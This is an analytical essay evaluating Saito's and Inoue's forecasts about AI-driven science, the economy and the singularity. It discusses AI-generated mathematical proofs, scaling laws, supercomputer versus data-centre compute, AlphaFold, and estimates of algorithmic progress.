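By 2026, though, AI systems were proposing ideas in bulk and machines were checking them. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with heavy help from AI, proved that infinite speeds can arise without an outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

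On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

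These results were verified by proof checkers, which are programs that confirm that each step of an argument follows from the axioms and earlier steps. They don't need a supercomputer. Simulation could not have verified the results, because a simulated fluid exists on a finite grid, where speeds can become very large but never infinite, and no computer can check every subspace of an infinite-dimensional space one by one. Saito allowed that some hypotheses could be checked by calculation alone, but he expected most to be tested by virtual experiments.

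Answers are harder to check outside pure mathematics. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. They compared its answers with human solutions, several of which turned out to be wrong. The problems were well defined, so the model was answering physicists' questions rather than proposing new laws.

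AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model and measuring whether it improves. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Inventing new methods is harder. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could find a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

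A more basic limit is that a simulation can only show what would follow if the equations it assumes were true. Saito cited gravitational waves as a century-old hypothesis that scientists could confirm only by building expensive equipment, and argued that virtual experiments would remove that obstacle. But by 2005 physicists had successfully simulated merging black holes and the waves they would emit, and they still needed detectors because the simulation assumed Einstein's equations. A simulated test of a unified theory would have the same problem.

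Saito's pairing of AI and supercomputers makes more sense where scientists already trust the equations. *The Convergence of HPC AI and Quantum* (Matsuoka, 2025) describes an earthquake simulation on Fugaku that used AI to reach the equivalent of 10 exaflops, with details as fine as 12.5 centimetres. It also describes a joint American and Japanese project to build a digital copy of a whole brain. AI made the earthquake simulation faster, whereas Saito wanted it to supply the hypotheses.

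The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, comes closer to the full loop. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect AI models and agents to its laboratories' supercomputers and data, so that the agents could test hypotheses and automate research. Fusion is one of the mission's priority fields. The order set a target of a first working demonstration within 270 days and called for a review of robotic laboratories that could run experiments under AI direction. Such laboratories matter because physical experiments can catch errors that a simulation would share with the theory it is testing.

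There is therefore a strong case for Saito. In 2016, when AI was known mainly for winning at Go, he predicted that it would generate scientific ideas on a scale no human team could match and that computers would check them. Much of that is now happening in mathematics. But unlike a proof, which only has to be checked, a reactor requires steel, magnets, permits and years of testing. Saito expected the discoveries from this loop of generating and checking ideas to turn into free goods almost automatically, and they haven't.

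### Inoue's position in 2026

Saito's co-author, the economist Tomohiro Inoue, has long been more cautious about the social outcome. In the 2017 discussion *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"?*, Inoue expected general-purpose AI around 2030 and thought a basic income would probably be necessary.

Inoue still held much the same view in 2026, when he prepared slides for Japan's communications ministry titled *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Work in the society of 2050"). In them, he dated general AI to "around 2030?", with the question mark, and general-purpose robots to the 2030s. He defines general AI as a system that can do most of what an average worker does on a computer. He expects it to threaten office jobs first, and manual jobs once it is built into robots.

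His model of the economy explains why he expects both wealth and unemployment. Output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines, including AI and robots, and A is their productivity. Human labour doesn't appear. If society invests a share s of output, machines wear out at rate δ and productivity grows at rate g, then output grows at

sA₀e^(gt) − δ + g

where A₀ is the starting productivity and t is time. The first term keeps increasing, so growth itself speeds up, whereas Inoue expects a normal economy to settle at about 2 percent a year. But the model has no wages, so people without capital need another source of income. Inoue's answer is a payment to everyone, with ¥70,000 a month as his example. He also warns that demand may not keep up with production, which could cause a deep deflationary slump.

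Inoue expects that by 2050 a small minority will work in creative, managerial and caring jobs, while most people will centre their lives on hobbies, housework, children or play. He argues that some work will remain because people must keep making the important decisions as long as AI might run out of control.

This future is milder than Saito's and comes 25 years later. It also contradicts Saito on money, since a basic income is useful only if food and housing still have prices.

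### The dates

**The forecast for 2025 failed.** Earlier government support would hardly have put fusion plants on the grid by then, let alone made food and housing free. Saito could still argue that his conditions, public understanding and government support, were not met. The Genesis Mission, for example, began only five weeks before the end of 2025.

Saito forecast a pre-singularity within five years of exascale. Counted from Frontier, the deadline is May 2027, which has not yet passed. If the reported run of China's OceanLight counts, the five years ended in March 2026 and the forecast has already failed. The choice of machine hardly matters, because the chance of free energy and necessities by May 2027 is close to zero.

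**The 2015 book's forecast, for about 2030, is not yet due.** It will very probably fail too, even with the deadline moved to 2032 to allow for Frontier's late arrival. CFS, Helion and TAE say they will deliver commercial fusion plants by the early 2030s, according to Gibney. Even if all of them arrived on time, a few plants would not power a country.

Saito's forecast of a singularity by 2030 is not yet due, and it is harder to dismiss. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the AI critic Gary Marcus rules out a singularity this decade and doubts there will ever be a single moment that deserves the name, because intelligence has many dimensions and progress on them is uneven. He is probably right about the single moment. But AI already does a growing share of AI research, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so rapid self-improvement by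 2030 is a real possibility. Saito expected free food and housing to come before superhuman intelligence, but the reverse now looks much more likely.

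## Whether supercomputer hardware was the route to advanced AI

AI advanced because computers became far more powerful, as Saito expected. Developers trained neural networks on enormous collections of text, using low-precision chips in commercial data centres. They did not need the brain-modelled processor or the 64-bit exascale computer that he planned.

### The brain-sized processor and the AI engine

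Saito's most ambitious design was a processor that imitated the brain. It would have 100 billion cores in place of neurons and 100 trillion links in place of synapses, according to Matsuda's article in University Journal. At the 2015 Tokyo conference, Saito said that enough artificial neurons and synapses to match the ability of one human, which he called "1H", could in theory fit into 800 cubic centimetres, Dentsu-ho reported. He planned to stack extremely thin chips and link them by magnetic coupling, which passes signals between layers without wires.

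Dividing 800 cubic centimetres among 100 billion cores gives each core and its thousand links a cube 20 micrometres across. A core of the PEZY-SC4, the most advanced chip on Saito's roadmap, would have covered about 46,000 square micrometres, over 100 times the area of one face of that cube. The design was far beyond anything his company was close to making, though this comparison doesn't prove it impossible, because brain-like cores could be much simpler than the SC4's.

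Saito also described a supercomputer with circuits equivalent to 7.3 billion human brains, one for everyone then alive, in a volume of six litres, according to Dentsu-ho's *WIRED Hosts "Singularity Summit" to Explore AI and Humanity's Future* (2015). Six litres would hold seven and a half brains of 800 cubic centimetres each, so each brain-sized volume would have to do the work of about a billion brains. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second and a chip switches about a billion times, so the difference in speed accounts for a factor of only a few million. Speed alone would not add intelligence either. Saito made this point in his 2017 slides, noting that a mouse's brain would be no cleverer if it ran 100 times faster.

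Nobody has built such a processor. Darwin Monkey, which China's Zhejiang University announced in August 2025, is one of the largest brain-inspired computers, with about 2 billion artificial neurons and over 100 billion synapses. It has 2 percent of the neurons in Saito's design and about a thousandth of the connections. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Saito gave no date for his processor in either account, so the forecast is too vague to judge.

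The AI engine was due by the end of 2018. Saito responded to the unexpectedly fast progress of AI by proposing more hardware, and his slides list fast, large memory and variable-precision matrix arithmetic as the engine's main features. This was a good design, because AI chips now spend most of their time multiplying large matrices of low-precision numbers.

The target of a 1,000-fold speed-up over the engines of 2016 was unrealistic. Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2016, the P100, could perform about 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its 2017 successor, the V100, about 125 trillion. Even the H100 of 2022, at about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, was less than 100 times as fast as the P100.

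### The route that worked

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train a language model, developers have the network predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, then adjust every parameter slightly to make the right answer more likely. After trillions of tokens, it has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these help it predict.

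In June 2017, three months after Saito showed his slides, Google researchers published the design that made this practical on a large scale, the transformer, in *Attention Is All You Need*. The leading language networks before it, called LSTMs, read a text one token at a time, which left much of a parallel chip idle. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once. For each token it computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers, and combines them as

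softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V are the grids of queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ scores how relevant each token is to each other token. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the network uses them to mix the values. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, the operation that graphics chips (GPUs) do best.

Scaling laws then told developers how much better a larger model would be. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022:

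L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B and E are constants, and E is the error that would remain however large the model became. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold divides the second term by 2.2. Training takes about 6ND operations, two per parameter per token to make the predictions and four to work out the corrections.

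With a fixed computing budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised in 2020 that most extra computing should go into larger models, but Hoffmann's group found in 2022 that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. In the two years between, developers with plenty of hardware had poor advice on how to use it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later research traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the test models.

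Once companies could predict the return on a larger training run, they paid for one after another. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, much faster than Saito's yearly doubling. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, or roughly 1,500 exaflops at 16 bits.

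### Frontier against the largest training runs

At 1.1 exaflops, Frontier performs about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which would take Frontier about seven months.

But 1.1 exaflops is Frontier's 64-bit speed, and a fairer comparison uses its 16-bit speed. The machine has 75,264 GPUs, counting each half of its dual chips as one, according to *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024). At 191.5 teraflops each, their combined peak is 14.4 exaflops. Real training reaches only part of this, because processors wait for data and for each other. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes a test with a 320-billion-parameter model on 32,768 of the GPUs, which reached 22 percent of peak. At that rate, the whole machine would deliver 3.2 exaflops, or about 10^26 operations a year.

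| Model | Estimated training operations | Time on Frontier at 1.1 exaflops (64-bit) | Time on Frontier at 3.2 exaflops (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7 months | 11 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 14 years | 5 years |
| Claude Mythos | 10^27 | 29 years | 10 years |

The Grok 4 figure is for the largest training run known to Epoch AI. The Mythos figure is a guess from *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong forum page. It assumes hardware such as 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40 percent of their 8-bit peak, which gives 1.3 × 10^27. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives the same figure.

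The ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit speed varies from chip to chip. A 64-bit multiplier needs many times the circuitry of a 16-bit one, and 64-bit numbers take four times as much memory and bandwidth, so designers choose how much of a chip to give to each. Frontier's GPUs are eight times as fast at 16 bits as in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, while the ratio planned for Fugaku's successor is 50.

AI training also tolerates rounding error better than many simulations do. Each training step uses a small sample of text, so its corrections to the parameters are already noisy, and developers usually keep a 32-bit copy of the parameters to add up changes too small for 16 bits. In many simulations, each step starts from the result of the last, so rounding errors can build up. Atchley, Badia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting the Future of Supercomputing* that simulation and AI need similar machines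 "except for precision". Software can combine low-precision operations to imitate 64-bit matrix multiplication, but this takes up 30 to 50 percent of the memory and doesn't work for other kinds of arithmetic.

Saito was roughly right about the scale AI would need. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, training GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, which works out at about 2.6 exaflops of useful arithmetic. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so the run probably began around the time Frontier entered the TOP500. Advanced language models did arrive with exascale computing, but the computing was low-precision and a company paid for it. By December 2025 Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size a month.

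### Protein structure

Saito's slides also predicted that the next generation of supercomputers would make it possible to analyse proteins and then metabolism, as earlier computers had done for genes. This prediction is a good test of his approach because scientists tried both simulation and machine learning.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. To simulate folding, a computer calculates the forces on every atom and moves the atoms forward by about two femtoseconds (2 × 10^-15 seconds) at a time, so simulating a millisecond takes 500 billion steps. By 2011 Anton, a supercomputer built for this purpose, had folded a dozen small proteins this way, but it could not handle larger and slower-folding ones.

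In 2020, before any exascale machine existed, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein's shape, and it did so without simulating the folding. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species. Two amino acids that tend to mutate together often touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to compensate for a change in the other. A network that uses attention, like a transformer, refines these clues into estimates of how each pair of amino acids is positioned. A second network converts these estimates into 3D coordinates, and the program feeds the result back in several times to improve it.

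DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, which laboratories had determined by experiment over half a century, and later added the network's own most confident predictions. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. At their 16-bit peak of about 7.9 petaflops, those chips could have performed at most 7.5 × 10^21 operations in that time. Frontier can perform that many 64-bit operations in under two hours, and the K computer would have taken about eight days.

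The world had enough raw computing power for AlphaFold when Saito began asking for a machine 100 times faster than K. It lacked the right neural network, which had to be trained on data from decades of laboratory measurements. Saito deserves some credit for expecting computers to transform the study of proteins. But the metabolism part of his forecast is still far off, since knowing the shapes of a cell's proteins doesn't reveal how thousands of them interact over time.

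### Language models on the supercomputers

Researchers have also trained language models on the machines Saito forecast. In May 2024, a Japanese team released Fugaku-LLM, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on the Fugaku supercomputer. Fugaku has no GPUs, so the team had to adapt standard AI software to its processors. Tokyo Tech (2024) reported that the team made calculations six times faster and communication between processors three times faster than in earlier work.

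The team trained the model on 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes, less than a tenth of the machine, using 380 billion tokens, about 60 percent of them Japanese. It scored 9.18 out of 10 on the humanities and social science part of a Japanese benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Fugaku-LLM is an open source language model optimized for Japanese*. The model was useful for Japan but far behind the frontier. By the 6ND rule, its training took 3 × 10^22 operations, about one seven-hundredth of GPT-4's.

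The largest tests on Frontier measured speed and did not produce finished models. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) reports that models of 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters ran at 38, 36 and 32 percent of peak speed. The trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory, and each GPU has 64 gigabytes, so one copy has to be spread over more than 200 GPUs. The team split the calculations within each layer across GPUs, placed successive layers on different GPUs, and trained further copies of the model on different text. The more the work is split, the more time the GPUs spend communicating. The standard software was also written for Nvidia's chips and had to be converted for Frontier's AMD chips.

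*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that did finish training on Frontier, mostly in December 2024. It has 3.5 billion parameters and runs part of its network repeatedly before answering, which improves its scores on reasoning problems. Its developers trained it in 21 sessions of up to 12 hours and wrote their own code to get around a fault in communication between chips. They thought the run might be the largest completed on AMD hardware, by number of devices. A shared scientific machine is good for testing unusual ideas, but its operators can't easily give a single project the whole machine for months.

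Japan's planners have since made AI a priority. FugakuNEXT, due around 2030, will be the country's first flagship supercomputer with GPUs, which Nvidia is designing, according to AIwire (2025). Matsuoka gives its targets as at least 3 exaflops at 64 bits, 150 at 16 bits and 300 at 8 bits, using under 40 megawatts. The 64-bit target is about six times Fugaku's theoretical peak, and the 16-bit target is about 70 times. The official figure of over 600 exaflops in insideHPC's *RIKEN Teams with Fujitsu and NVIDIA on FugakuNEXT HPC-AI Platform* (2025) also counts operations on zeros, which the chip skips.

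FugakuNEXT's purpose is close to the loop Saito described, in which AI generates hypotheses and simulations test them. RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System "FugakuNEXT"* (2026) calls for closely coupling simulation and AI to automate research, "including scientific hypothesis generation and validation". The machine is meant to run existing programs 5 to 10 times as fast as Fugaku, and tens of times as fast where AI can replace part of a simulation. Japan's designers now expect more of the gain to come from better methods than from faster 64-bit hardware.

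### How much came from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide the best recent evidence for the hardware forecasters in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They analysed how 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer, and treated the rest as particular to each model. Ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 percent.

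For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. Compute had grown about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry had improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Know-how mattered much more among smaller models. The most efficient developer got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did.

These results may understate the importance of methods today. The data end in March 2025, just as companies began to train models heavily by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and the 6ND formula leaves that stage out. Grok 4 had a record amount of initial training, but testers did not find it much better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

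Estimates of software progress vary widely. Epoch AI guesses in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50, and attributes much of this to better data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at only 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16 to 60 by tracking the model that matches an earlier one with the least compute, which includes the benefit of copying methods that others have already found.

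The contributions of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small transformers and found that, together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. But switching from LSTMs to transformers saved more compute at larger scales, with the factor rising from about 8 to 29 within their experiments. They estimate that this switch and the corrected scaling law account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could explain by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from tiny models to ones that used about 100,000 times more compute. If it is roughly right, the transformer and the hardware would each have brought much less without the other.

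Much of the growth in compute came from higher spending rather than faster chips. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, while the compute AI chips deliver per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold. Together these account for the fivefold yearly growth in compute, with gains in compute per dollar contributing only about a quarter of it on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters who extrapolated chip performance got the direction right, but they could not have predicted the size of the AI boom from those trends.

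Saito had adopted Kurzweil's method, which was to plot how much computing a dollar buys, extend the curve, and see when it would pass the capacity of the human brain. Kurzweil estimated that a working imitation of the brain would need about 10^16 calculations per second. Nakashima and Tsuda (2025), in *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている* ("AI systems are evolving faster than exponentially"), object that this method ignores the programs. A denser chip can hold a larger program as well as run faster, and they argue that a program N times larger can handle more than N times the information. They conclude that progress should be faster than exponential.

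Their objection is fair, though Kurzweil did expect engineers to get the software by studying the brain. Their conclusion is much weaker. A larger network still needs enough data to train it, the scaling laws show diminishing returns, and training compute has grown at a steady exponential rate.

The K computer shows that raw speed alone was not enough for advanced AI. In 2011 it reached Kurzweil's figure for the brain's computing speed, but it was not intelligent. In one year at its Linpack speed, it could have performed about 3 × 10^23 operations, as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. But the transformer had not been invented, and nobody knew that such a training run would be worth a year of a national supercomputer's time. Cheaper computing helped researchers make these discoveries because they could afford thousands of failed experiments, and this is the strongest point in the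 hardware forecasters' favour.
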